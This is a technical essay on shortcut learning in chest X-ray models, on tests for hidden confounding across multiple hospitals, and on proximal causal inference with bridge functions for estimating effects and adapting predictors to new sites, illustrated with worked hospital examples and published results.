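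In *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers of a network in which a shortcut appears. They found that a model's reliance on a shortcut correlates with the shortcut's visual complexity and the depth at which it emerges in the network.

### Editing the image

Changing one feature of an image and leaving the rest alone tests more directly whether a model uses that feature. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers that label left or right between a covid-19 X-ray and a negative one. The predicted log-odds of covid-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Because any cut-and-paste might change a network's prediction, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. At most four of these had a larger effect than the marker. Moving a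 patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they usually appeared in the covid-19 collection, also raised the predicted odds.

These edits show that the model used the markers and the shoulders in those images, but not how much of its accuracy across all patients depends on them. The researchers could also only edit features they already suspected.

Image generators can now make edits that nobody could make by hand. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) adds a disease to a real X-ray in response to a text prompt. Two radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. The requested finding appeared in 89% to 99% of images for six of the eight conditions tested, and the researchers dropped the other two.

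The researchers then edited normal X-rays to add one disease, and every existing model they tested raised its predictions for others. Ark+ was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every other condition by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some of these increases may have been correct, because the edits sometimes introduced conditions the researchers had not asked for. For most of the other conditions they requested, an enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images. When they requested fluid in the lungs, it appeared in 92%.

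The edited images also helped in training. On Spanish X-rays from outside the training data, a model trained on NIH X-rays plus edited images had a higher AUROC for five of six conditions than an existing model trained on NIH X-rays alone. The AUROC for hernia, for example, was 0.898 rather than 0.784, but it was slightly lower for lung masses. Because the training edits added one disease at a time, the model tended to underestimate other diseases when one was already present.

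### Shortcuts that controls miss

Covering the lungs would not reveal every shortcut in a chest X-ray. A collapsed lung is often treated with a chest drain, a tube that is visible in the image. In *Shortcuts in Public Medical Image Datasets*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Skovdal and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.96 for detecting collapsed lungs in a set of images with drains and 0.89 in a set without them. The drain lies inside the chest, so a black square over the lungs would hide both it and the disease, and the control would not reveal the shortcut. Text at the edge of an image would remain visible. In the same study, removing images with text lowered a breast cancer model's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.68, although the remaining patients may also have been harder to classify.

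A model can also pass every negative control because it relies on real medical information. The pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a low risk of death used a correct diagnosis from the patient's history. An input control would not detect the effect of asthma, because it removes the diagnosis along with the other medical content. Asthma would not help to predict an unrelated outcome such as an ingrowing toenail, and data from one hospital include no second site for a control to distinguish. The model would still underestimate the risk of death for patients with asthma at a hospital that treats them on an ordinary ward.

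## Testing for hidden confounding by comparing hospitals

To use a negative control, an analyst must already know that one variable cannot affect another. With records from many hospitals, the analyst can test for hidden confounding without such a variable, but must make an assumption about how the hospitals differ.

One hospital's records are not enough to detect hidden confounding. At hospital A, 34% of patients with an order for the blood test die, compared with 11% of the rest, because frailty affects both orders and deaths. But the figures would be the same if all patients were alike, doctors ordered the test for a random 34% of them, and the test itself raised the risk of death from 11% to 34%. Both explanations lead to the same table of orders and deaths, so more patients from A would not help to tell them apart.

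Patients with an order for the test have the same risk as other patients at hospital B and a lower risk at hospital C. This rules out the possibility that the test does the same harm at every hospital, but it could still harm patients at A and help them at C.

### Other patients as a clue

Karlsson and Krijthe (2023), in *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments*, found an assumption that can settle the question. In their model, every hospital has its own version of each causal mechanism:

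- **Θ_T** governs how doctors decide whom to treat.
- **Θ_Y** governs how the outcome depends on its causes.
- **Θ_X** and **Θ_U** govern the recorded confounders X and the hidden variable U.

The model first draws these mechanisms at random for each hospital, then draws patients according to them. The crucial assumption is the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that knowing one mechanism gives no information about another, and changing one does not change another. Knowing how readily a hospital orders tests would then not help predict how frail its patients are, or how likely its frail patients are to die. The theorem also assumes that all hospitals share one causal diagram, that the mechanisms vary between hospitals, that the outcome does not affect treatment, and that no two effects cancel exactly (faithfulness).

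Take any two patients i and j at the same hospital. Under these assumptions, there is hidden confounding between treatment T and outcome Y if and only if

Tⱼ and Yᵢ are dependent given Tᵢ, Xᵢ and Xⱼ

After adjustment, one patient's treatment should not help predict another patient's outcome. The analyst must not adjust for the hospital itself, because patients within a known hospital are independent of each other, so the sign of hidden confounding would disappear.

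To prove the theorem, Karlsson and Krijthe listed all 40 causal diagrams that their assumptions allow and had a program check each one. The dependence appeared only in the diagrams where U causes both treatment and outcome. One path that carries it is

Tⱼ ← Θ_T → Tᵢ ← Uᵢ → Yᵢ

Patient i's treatment depends on both the hospital's policy and the patient's own frailty, so holding that treatment constant makes policy and frailty associated. A test order probably means the doctors saw something worrying if the hospital seldom tests anyone, but it means little if the hospital tests nearly everyone. Patient j's treatment is a clue to which kind of hospital it is, and therefore to patient i's frailty once patient i's treatment is known.

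In the running example, 34% of patients get the test at A, 50% at B and 48% at C. Suppose two patients come from the same hospital, which is equally likely to be any of the three. If both have an order for the test, the probability that they are at A is 0.34² / (0.34² + 0.5² + 0.48²) = 19%. If only the first patient has one, the probability is 31%. An order indicates a higher risk of death at A than elsewhere, so the first patient's risk is higher when the second has no order.

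| | Other patient has an order | Other patient has none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk for a patient with an order | 19.8% | 21.8% |
| Risk for a patient without one | 18.3% | 16.9% |

If the hospitals recorded frailty and the analyst adjusted for it, these differences would disappear, as the theorem says they should.

### How many hospitals the test needs

The analyst picks two patients from every hospital. Each pair forms one row of data, so the sample size is the number of hospitals. A standard conditional independence test then checks whether Tⱼ still helps to predict Yᵢ. With one pair per hospital, the test would need about 22,000 hospitals like A, B and C to detect the small differences in the table 80% of the time.

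Karlsson and Krijthe therefore repeat the test on new pairs until they run out of patients, and combine the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. They treat the repeated tests as independent, which is doubtful because the pairs come from the same hospitals. If the hospitals that order more tests happen to have higher death rates, every round will reflect that coincidence, and combining the rounds will make it look like stronger evidence.

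The first test of the method used simulated data with a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, where a number λ set how strongly the hidden variable affected the outcome. Detection became more likely as λ rose from 0 to 10 and as the number of sites grew. Adding patients at each site also made detection more likely, and did so faster when there were more sites.

They then used records of US twin births from 1989 to 1991, with the state of birth as the site, which gave 51 sites. The covariates, such as the parents' ages and the number of prenatal visits, were real, but the researchers generated the treatment and outcome from these covariates so that they knew the right answer. They created hidden confounding by withholding some covariates. The test statistic grew with the bias from the missing covariates. With every confounder included, the false-alarm rate was close to the intended 5%. Hidden confounding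 was harder to detect when the analysis had to adjust for many recorded confounders, so the test was less likely to find one missing confounder out of five than one out of three.

*Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) reports less favourable results from later simulations, in which Karlsson and Krijthe reran their original software on 100 sites with 50 patients each. The software detected hidden confounding 80% of the time but raised a false alarm in 28% of datasets that had none. They attributed this to poorly calibrated p-values, whose errors Fisher's method had amplified. A corrected version that used the smallest p-value instead detected confounding 88% of the time.

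### Testing the mechanisms directly

The 2025 paper also introduced a more efficient test, which compares whole hospitals instead of pairs of patients:

1. At each hospital, fit one model of treatment given the recorded confounders, and another of the outcome given treatment and those confounders.
2. Calculate the covariance, across hospitals, between each coefficient of the treatment model and each coefficient of the outcome model. The test statistic is the square root of the sum of the squared covariances.
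3. Resample the patients, refit the models, and shuffle the treatment models among the hospitals. Repeat this 1,000 times to learn how large the statistic would be if the mechanisms were independent.

A simplified linear case shows why confounding ties the two models together. Suppose that

T = a + U + noise, Y = b + c·T + d·U + noise

where a is the hospital's readiness to treat and m is the average of U there. Write v for the variance of U within a hospital and w for the variance of the noise in T. The average treatment at the hospital is a + m. An analyst who cannot see U and regresses Y on T gets the intercept

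b + d · (w·m − v·a) / (v + w)

Both expressions contain a and m, so they usually vary together across hospitals. Without confounding (d = 0), the intercept is b, which varies independently of the hospital's treatment policy.

By the same formula, the covariance between the two expressions is zero when Var(m) / v = Var(a) / w, where Var is the variance between hospitals. This means that frailty and readiness to treat vary between hospitals in the same proportion as frailty and the noise vary within them. Karlsson and Krijthe had already found this cancellation in their original test, which missed nearly all confounding close to that point even with 1,000 sites. The new test can also miss confounding when the covariance is zero, because zero covariance means full independence if a and m follow normal distributions and only they and b vary between hospitals. This is an exception to their 2025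 theorem, which states that shared parameters are enough to create dependence.

In the hospital example, the test would compare the share of patients who have an order with the risk of death after an order. Across hospitals A, B and C, the correlation between the two is −0.93. With ten large hospitals of these types, that pattern would usually be enough to detect hidden confounding. Three hospitals are too few, however many patients they have, because three treatment models can be matched with three outcome models in only six ways, so a test based on shuffling them cannot give a p-value below 1/6.

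### When true effects differ

A simpler approach is to test whether patients with the same treatment and recorded confounders have different outcomes at different hospitals, or whether the estimated effects of treatment differ. Either test would correctly detect hidden confounding at A, B and C. But both assume that, without hidden confounding, the results would be the same at every hospital. Outcomes can differ for other reasons, such as better nursing or an unrecorded cause of death that has no influence on treatment. If that cause also changes how well treatment works, the true effects will differ too.

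Suppose four hospitals order the blood test at random. Two order it for 30% of patients and two for 60%. In each pair, one hospital has a death rate of 15% and the other 25%. There is no confounding, but the simpler test wrongly reports it because the death rates differ. Karlsson and Krijthe's condition holds, because another patient's order at the same hospital gives information about the ordering rate, which is unrelated to the death rate. The risk of death for a patient with an order is 20% whether or not the other patient has one.

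Karlsson and Krijthe used simulations with 100 sites and 100 patients per site to measure the difference. The table shows how often each test indicated a problem.

| Test | No confounding, same baseline outcome | No confounding, baseline varies | Confounding, same baseline | Confounding, baseline varies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Differences in outcomes between sites | 4% | 81% | 75% | 86% |
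| Pairs of patients | 3% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| Coefficients of the fitted models | 1% | 5% | 100% | 100% |

In these simulations, all the relationships were linear, and the tests assumed they were. When the true relationships were cubic and the tests still assumed straight lines, the method based on coefficients raised a false alarm in 62% of datasets without confounding and detected confounding in 60% of datasets with it, so it could not distinguish the two. Cubic models fixed the problem, raising detection to 100% and reducing false alarms to at most 4%. With real hospital data, the analyst does not know which shape is correct, so a positive result may only mean that they chose the wrong one.

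### Specialist centres and other linked differences

Independent mechanisms are implausible at many hospitals. A specialist centre, for example, attracts sicker patients and also tests more of them. Suppose the data came from only two of the four hospitals above, an ordinary one that tests 30% of patients and has a 15% death rate, and a specialist centre that tests 60% and has a 25% death rate. Doctors at both still order tests at random, so there is no confounding within either hospital. Yet a patient with an order has a 23% risk of death if another patient at the same hospital also has one, and 20% if not. With enough hospitals of these two kinds, the statistical test would indicate hidden confounding.

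Karlsson and Krijthe examined every pair of mechanisms and found that dependence between the two could cause false alarms for every pair but one. The exception is dependence between the recorded and the hidden confounders, as when hospitals with older patients also have frailer ones. But a hospital's treatment policy often depends on its patients. For example, it may adopt a sepsis protocol because it sees many cases of sepsis. A wealthy hospital may also test more and treat better.

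Pooling countries can create the same problem if one country's hospitals both test more and have lower death rates. Karlsson and Krijthe advise analysts to decide which population they are asking about, and to leave out the other country's hospitals if the mechanisms do not overlap. Selection can also cause a false alarm if both treatment and outcome affect who appears in the records and the rule for inclusion varies between hospitals. A rule that is the same at every hospital does not have this effect.

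They recommend first checking that treatment policy varies between the hospitals after adjustment for X, because the test works only if the policy or the distribution of the hidden variable varies. A positive result then means hidden confounding, dependent mechanisms or both. They read a negative result as evidence of no hidden confounding, because they argue that dependent mechanisms can only cause false positives. That conclusion is too strong for most hospital consortia, because a test with a dozen hospitals may lack power, and dependence between mechanisms can also offset the effect of a confounder.

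### Measuring confounding, and a test for one dataset

Other researchers use changes in mechanisms to find which variables are confounded or how strongly. In *Identifying Confounding from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, Mameche, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2024) use a criterion based on mutual information to look for sets of variables whose mechanisms appear to change together across sites. If unrelated mechanisms keep changing together, a shared hidden cause could explain it.

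Reddy and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts*, propose several measures on a scale from 0 to 1. One compares what an analyst expects of Y after observing X with what would happen if someone set X by intervention. Let I(X → Y) and I(Y → X) be the average gaps between observation and intervention in the two directions, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergences. The measure is

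1 − exp(−min[I(X → Y), I(Y → X)])

Without confounding, at least one of the gaps is zero, so the measure is zero. For test orders and deaths at hospital A, it is only 0.03, even though confounding accounts for the entire threefold difference in risk. The value is low because the measure reflects how much information the association carries, which is little when most patients survive. The measure also requires data from interventions on both variables. Hospital B's random ordering could serve as the intervention on the test, but no hospital can supply one on death. The other measures need only changes in the mechanisms, but they all assume that few mechanisms change at once, and hospitals usually differ in many ways.

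Chen, Mao and colleagues (2026) say in *Detecting Unobserved Confounders* that their test can find hidden confounding in a single dataset. They fit two flexible regressions of the outcome on treatment and covariates, one ordinary and one that gives more weight to patients with large input values. If the coefficients differ, they conclude that there is a hidden confounder. On the twin data, the test detected more than 95% of cases once the confounding was strong enough, with no false alarms. Karlsson and Krijthe's original method detected nothing in those data because it needs several sites. With several sites, the two methods performed similarly, but the new one took 69 seconds for 100 trials and the older one took 2,658 seconds.

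Chen and colleagues state that the two sets of coefficients agree if and only if there is no hidden confounder, but this cannot be true for every choice of regression. If the regression is flexible enough to represent the average outcome for every combination of inputs, both versions will fit that average, so their coefficients will agree even when there is confounding. The simplest case is a table of deaths with and without an order, where any positive weights leave the two risks at hospital A at 34% and 11%. The test works when confounding gives the relationship a shape that the chosen regression cannot fit. It therefore replaces the assumption about hospitals with an assumption about the shape of that relationship, and does not solve the problem of the two accounts at hospital A.

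### What a positive result means for a predictor

Someone building a predictor can run these tests on one input at a time, treating it as the "treatment" and adjusting for recorded causes of both that input and the outcome. A positive result for test orders is a good reason to check whether they predict death equally well at every training hospital. The result does not identify the hidden variable or show how much accuracy a model would lose at a new hospital. It also does not show that dropping test orders would help, because they may still carry useful information about frailty at that hospital.

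A comparison of hospitals that falsely suggests confounding can still reveal a problem with prediction. If the ordinary hospital and the specialist centre contribute equal numbers of patients, a pooled model will predict a 22% risk of death with an order and 19% without, even though the order is uninformative within each hospital. The predictions differ because the order indicates which hospital the patient is more likely to be in.

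A correct negative result can be equally misleading. At the four hospitals with random ordering, the pooled model predicts 20% for everyone, which is five percentage points too high at two hospitals and five too low at the other two. The simpler test of whether outcomes differ between sites is therefore more relevant to a developer than its false-alarm rate suggests, because developers can use it to check whether predictions hold across hospitals, whereas the test of independent mechanisms is for investigating why they might not.

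Even a clear difference between hospitals has more than one explanation. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, imagine two hospitals that use the same model to flag patients at high risk from sepsis. The model misses 10% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 10% of those without. Sepsis affects 30% of patients at the first hospital and 70% at the second. At both, 80% of patients with sepsis die, compared with 20% of the rest. Among flagged patients, 79% have sepsis at the first hospital and 95% at the second, so mortality is 67.6% and 77.3%. This is a gap of 9.6 percentage points, even though patients with the same true sepsis status are equally likely to die at either hospital.

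The same records would arise if the flag captured a patient's condition perfectly and the second hospital gave worse care. About 340 flagged patients per hospital would be enough to detect the gap 80% of the time, but no number of patients would show which explanation was right. Shahin and colleagues prove that, in general, a comparison between sites can refute the joint claim that biology is the same everywhere and that the model's inputs capture all relevant differences between patients, but cannot show which part is false. Agreement between sites does not prove the claim.

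Data from many hospitals can help overcome this limit if care varies independently of case mix. Mortality among flagged patients would then rise with the share of patients flagged if differences in case mix were the explanation, but would show no such pattern if differences in care were. With only two hospitals, an apparent pattern could be a coincidence.

With only two, a developer can still assume an error rate for the flag and calculate how much of the gap case mix could explain, as Shahin and colleagues do. At a 5% error rate, case mix could account for at most 7.5 of the 9.6 points, so something else would have to explain the rest. At 10%, it could account for up to 16 points, which is more than the whole gap.

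## Correcting for an unmeasured cause with proxies

An analyst with only one imperfect measure of a hidden confounder has to assume how accurate it is. Proximal causal inference uses two proxies for the confounder, a negative control outcome and a negative control exposure, with the aim of removing the bias rather than only detecting it. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, proved that two suitable proxies can be enough to identify the causal effect even when their accuracy is unknown.

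### The bridge function

With W again the control outcome and Z the control exposure, the method needs two independence conditions:

- W ⊥ (X, Z) | U
- Y ⊥ Z | X, U

Among patients with the same value of the unmeasured cause U, the outcome proxy must be unrelated to the exposure and to the other proxy, Z. Among patients with the same U and the same exposure, Z must be unrelated to the outcome.

A bridge function h(x, w) gives a number to each combination of exposure and outcome proxy. At every level u of the confounder, its average must equal the average outcome:

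Σ_w h(x, w) · P(w | u) = E[Y | x, u]

At hospital A, 20% of frail patients fall and 40% die, compared with 5% and 10% of the others. The blood test order changes neither risk, so the same two equations hold with and without an order:

0.80 · h(no fall) + 0.20 · h(fall) = 0.40

0.95 · h(no fall) + 0.05 · h(fall) = 0.10

The solution is 0 for no fall and 2 for a fall. To find the death rate if every patient had an order, the analyst averages the bridge over all patients, not only those who had one:

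Σ_w h(x, w) · P(w) = 0.905 × 0 + 0.095 × 2 = 19%

The answer without an order is also 19%, so the order has no effect. The crude rates were 34% and 11%.

A bridge value can exceed 1 because it is not any patient's risk. Five frail patients have, on average, one fall and two deaths among them, so each fall has to count for two deaths. The ratio is the same among 20 other patients.

In the earlier falls calculation, dividing one risk ratio by another worked only when frailty affected falls and deaths equally strongly. The bridge adjusts to the strength of the proxy:

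| Frail patients who fall | Bridge, no fall | Bridge, fall | Average over all patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | −0.20 | 5.80 | 19% |
| 20% | 0 | 2 | 19% |
| 40% | 0.06 | 0.91 | 19% |

### Why one proxy is not enough

The two equations for hospital A use death and fall rates by frailty, which nobody recorded. Patients with an order supply only one equation, because 16.9% of them fall and 33.8% die:

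0.831 · h(no fall) + 0.169 · h(fall) = 0.338

The values 0 and 2 satisfy it, but so does 0.338 for everyone, which would leave the confounding untouched. The second proxy provides another equation. Hospital A's other harmless test, which doctors order for 60% of frail patients and 20% of the rest, divides the patients into groups with different shares of frail people:

| Blood test order | Second test order | Patients who fall | Patients who die |
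| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 18.8% | 37.6% |
| Yes | No | 14.9% | 29.8% |
| No | Yes | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| No | No | 5.3% | 10.7% |

Among patients with a blood test order, the difference between the two bridge values is

(37.6 − 29.8) / (18.8 − 14.9) = 2

and the value for no fall is 0.376 − 2 × 0.188 = 0. The analyst has found the bridge without seeing frailty. In general, it solves

E[Y | x, z] = Σ_w h(x, w) · P(w | x, z)

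for every x and z, and every term except h comes from the records.

Ordinary adjustment for the same two proxies does much worse. Comparing patients with the same history of falls and second tests, then averaging over the hospital's patients, gives death rates of 31.8% with a blood test order and 11.9% without. Most of the confounding remains because frail and non-frail patients often have the same proxy values.

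The solution is trustworthy only if the proxies satisfy a completeness condition, which means that every difference in the mix of hidden types must change the distribution of the proxies. If the hidden variable has a fixed number of categories, each proxy needs at least as many. For example, a record of whether a patient fell can work for two levels of frailty but not for three. When all the variables have two levels, the analyst can check that W and Z are associated among patients with the same exposure, but cannot tell from the records how many levels frailty has.

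Miao and colleagues also give a test that can work when Z has too few categories to identify the effect. If the exposure has no effect, a single bridge must fit all the groups. One does at hospital A, because deaths are twice as common as falls in all four rows. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (2026) shows that one proxy can identify an effect under a stricter model of how the data arise.

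### Proxies in medical studies

Suitable pairs of proxies exist in real settings. *Identifying Interventional Joint Distributions via Extended Bridge Functions* (2026) uses traumatic injuries as the outcome proxy and the number of cancer screenings as the exposure proxy. *Kernel Methods for Unobserved Confounding* (Rahul Singh, 2020) describes a mammography study in which women who went to the dentist were less likely to die of breast cancer, and women who had mammograms were less likely to die of other causes. Neither association is plausibly causal, so dental care and death from other causes could serve as Z and W. *A confounding bridge approach for double negative control inference on causal effects* (2018) suggests future air pollution as a control exposure, because it cannot affect today's health.

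The most studied medical example is right heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a tube into the heart to measure pressures. The data cover 5,735 critically ill patients, of whom 2,184 had the procedure within 24 hours of entering intensive care. Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues (2020), in *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning*, estimated its effect on the number of days survived, up to 30. They used a linear bridge, which takes two regressions:

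1. Predict W from the exposure, Z and the other recorded variables.
2. Regress the outcome on the exposure, the other variables and the predicted W.

In ordinary regression, the procedure was associated with 1.25 fewer days of life (standard error 0.28). The proxy method estimated a loss of 1.80 days (standard error 0.43).

The weak point is the choice of proxies. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues divided four blood measurements into two sets of proxies, Z and W, by how strongly each was associated with treatment and survival. Carbon dioxide and a measure of oxygenation became Z, and blood pH and the share of red cells became W. But carbon dioxide directly lowers blood pH, so these two may be related even among patients with the same hidden state, and the method assumes they are not.

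Later analyses of the same data do not settle the size of the effect. *Semiparametric proximal causal inference* (2020) combined the outcome bridge with a treatment bridge, a function of Z that reweights patients instead of predicting their outcomes. The combined estimator needs only one of the two bridge models to be correct. Like the estimators based on each bridge alone, it indicated that the procedure was more harmful than standard methods suggest. This agreement supports the bridge models but not the proxies, because all three estimators used the same proxies. *Regression-Based Proximal Causal Inference* (2024) used a logistic version and found little difference from ordinary regression (−0.40 against −0.36 on the log-odds scale). *Design-Assisted Regression* (2026) obtained an estimate of −0.96 days with an estimator that uses the predicted W.

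*Automating the Selection of Proxy Variables of Unmeasured Confounders* (2024) presents an algorithm that searches the data for valid proxies, intended to replace judgement. Analysts still have to make assumptions, but different ones, such as the linear relationships its estimator requires.

### Kernel methods and unstable estimates

When the proxies are continuous, the analyst has to recover the bridge, which is a whole curve or surface, from its averages. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues warn that small errors in the averages can cause large errors in the bridge. Several different bridges may fit, but they all give the same effect if completeness holds.

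Kernel methods reduce the instability by fitting flexible functions while penalising irregular ones. Mastouri, Zhu and colleagues developed two versions in *Proximal Causal Learning with Kernels* (2021). The first estimates how W is distributed for each combination of exposure, Z and covariates, then finds a smooth bridge whose averages over that distribution match the outcomes. The second finds a bridge in a single step, such that its errors, Y − h, are unrelated to any smooth function of the exposure, Z and covariates.

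They tested both on simulated data with a non-linear effect. The table gives the average absolute error with 1,000 observations.

| Method | Error |
| --- | --- |
| Kernel bridge, two steps | 0.49 |
| Kernel bridge, one step | 0.47 |
| Kernel regression adjusting for both proxies | 0.61 |
| Kernel regression without the proxies | 0.85 |
| Linear bridge | 1.10 |

The kernel bridges performed best, but their errors varied widely across the 20 simulated datasets, with standard deviations of about 0.3. The two-step version's error was 0.50 with 200 observations and barely fell with more data. The linear method was far less stable, with an average error of 17.6 at 500 observations.

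Weak proxies make the estimate unstable even when the bridge has only two values. At hospital A, the second test changes the fall rate by 3.9 percentage points among patients with a blood test order and 1.5 points among the others, and the analyst has to divide by these small differences. With 10,000 patients, the estimated effect of the order would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The crude comparison would have a standard error of 1 point, but it is wrong by 22 points.

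### Predicting at another hospital

A prediction model needs a different average of the same bridge. To estimate an effect, an analyst averages over all patients. To predict deaths at a new hospital, a developer averages over the patients there who have the same inputs:

E_new[Y | x] = Σ_w h(x, w) · P_new(w | x)

At hospital C, 6.9% of patients with an order fall, compared with 11.9% of those without. Doubling these rates gives the correct predicted risks, 14% and 24%. But an order has no effect at C, because the average risk over all its patients is 19% with or without an order. The predictions help find patients at high risk, but deciding whether to order more tests requires knowing the effect.

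Hospital C has to supply records of orders and falls, but not deaths. Its doctors can then predict death from the order alone, before any fall has happened. The AUROC is 0.58, the same as for a model trained at C, compared with 0.42 for A's model. It is lower than the 0.70 possible with recorded frailty because the model still has only one input.

The training hospitals can even replace the second proxy. Among patients with an order, 16.9% fall and 33.8% die at A, compared with 9.5% and 19% at B. These figures again give a bridge of 0 and 2, as do those for patients without an order. From the same two hospitals, invariant risk minimisation could learn only to predict 19% for everyone. The bridge does better because it also uses data on falls from all three hospitals.

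Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*. Their theory assumes that only the distribution of the hidden variable changes between sites. C breaks this assumption because its doctors follow a different ordering rule. The bridge still works there because it requires only that frailty's relationships with falls and with deaths stay the same across sites, and that falls remain unrelated to orders among equally frail patients. There must be at least as many training sites as levels of the hidden variable. If that variable is continuous, no finite number of sites can identify the bridge exactly without further assumptions.

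An earlier method needs less from the new site. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, use proxies only in training and ask the new hospital for nothing but inputs. They also require a "concept" in the training data, a variable through which the inputs are related to the outcome, such as a physician's summary. The method recovers the hidden groups, estimates from the new inputs how common each one has become, and reweights the predictions:

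P_new(Y | x) ∝ Σᵤ P(Y | x, u) · P(u | x) · P_new(u) / P(u)

Using less data requires a stronger assumption, that the new hospital follows A's ordering rule. If it does and 58% of its patients have an order, the inference that 60% are frail is correct. C doesn't follow that rule, and 48% of its patients have an order. The same reasoning there gives 47.5% frail instead of 30%, and predicted risks of 37% and 13% instead of 14% and 24%. This error can't be detected from C's data without the data on falls.

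### Results of adaptation

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data. When a hidden subgroup grew from 10% to 90% of the population, an unadapted model had an AUROC of 0.686. Adaptation raised this to 0.813, compared with 0.919 for a model trained on the new population. When the proxy was noisy, another version of the method did worse than no adaptation.

In their simulations, Tsai and colleagues trained each model on three sites. The table gives the share of patients in one hidden group and the AUROC at the new site.

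| Share at training sites | Share at new site | Pooled training | IRM | Bridge | Trained at new site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10%, 20%, 30% | 90% | 0.803 | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.943 |
| 40%, 50%, 60% | 90% | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.932 | 0.943 |
| 70%, 80%, 90% | 40% | 0.848 | 0.847 | 0.857 | 0.888 |

The bridge had an advantage over IRM in that it also used inputs and proxies from the new site. The gain was small in the last row, even though the shift was large.

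The test on medical data is less encouraging. Tsai and colleagues resampled chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection to create an artificial link between a patient's sex and a report of no abnormality. At the training site, 10% of women and 90% of men had normal X-rays, and the test sites ranged up to the reverse, with 90% of women and 10% of men. Patient age served as the proxy. With the text of the radiology report as a concept, adaptation recovered much of the performance of models trained at the test site. But the correct answers had come from those same reports, so a hospital that already has the reports could extract the answers directly and would hardly need the method.

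The version without reports, which trained on two sites, did only marginally better than pooled training and no better than similar models that used no data from the new site. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the sites were too few or too similar for such small samples, with 250 training images per site. Age may also have been a poor proxy, since they chose it on the expectation that it would correlate with abnormal findings. Reddy and colleagues' finding that proxies help generalisation does not show that any particular proxy is strong enough.

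### Weak or inconsistent proxies

In *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) address proxies that cannot distinguish every hidden type. They group the types that produce the same proxy distribution, and prove that a unique predictor can still exist if the training sites mix these groups in sufficiently different ways. Their algorithm selects where to collect more proxy data, and it had lower errors than earlier methods on synthetic and partly synthetic datasets.

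The proof requires that differences between groups of patients that affect the outcome also show up in the proxy. Suppose the proxy is falls and the outcome is death. Two kinds of patient both have a 5% risk of falling, but 10% of one kind die and 20% of the other. If a new hospital has more of the second kind, its fall rate will be the same but its death rate will be higher. No analysis of falls can detect that change, however many hospitals contribute data.

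Local recording habits can also distort the proxy. If staff at C recorded only half of all falls, the bridge would predict risks of 7% and 12%, half the true values. Staff could detect this by comparing the average prediction, 9.5%, with C's overall death rate, 19%, which can be found without linking deaths to individual records. This check would miss errors that cancel out in the average, such as too few recorded falls among patients with an order and too many among the others.

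When the outcome is easy to observe, even a perfectly recorded proxy is a poor substitute for it. With the bridge known exactly, reaching the same precision for C's risks takes more than twice as many patients using falls as it does counting deaths. Adaptation with proxies is therefore most useful for outcomes that take years to appear, such as cancer relapse, or that need an expert to identify.
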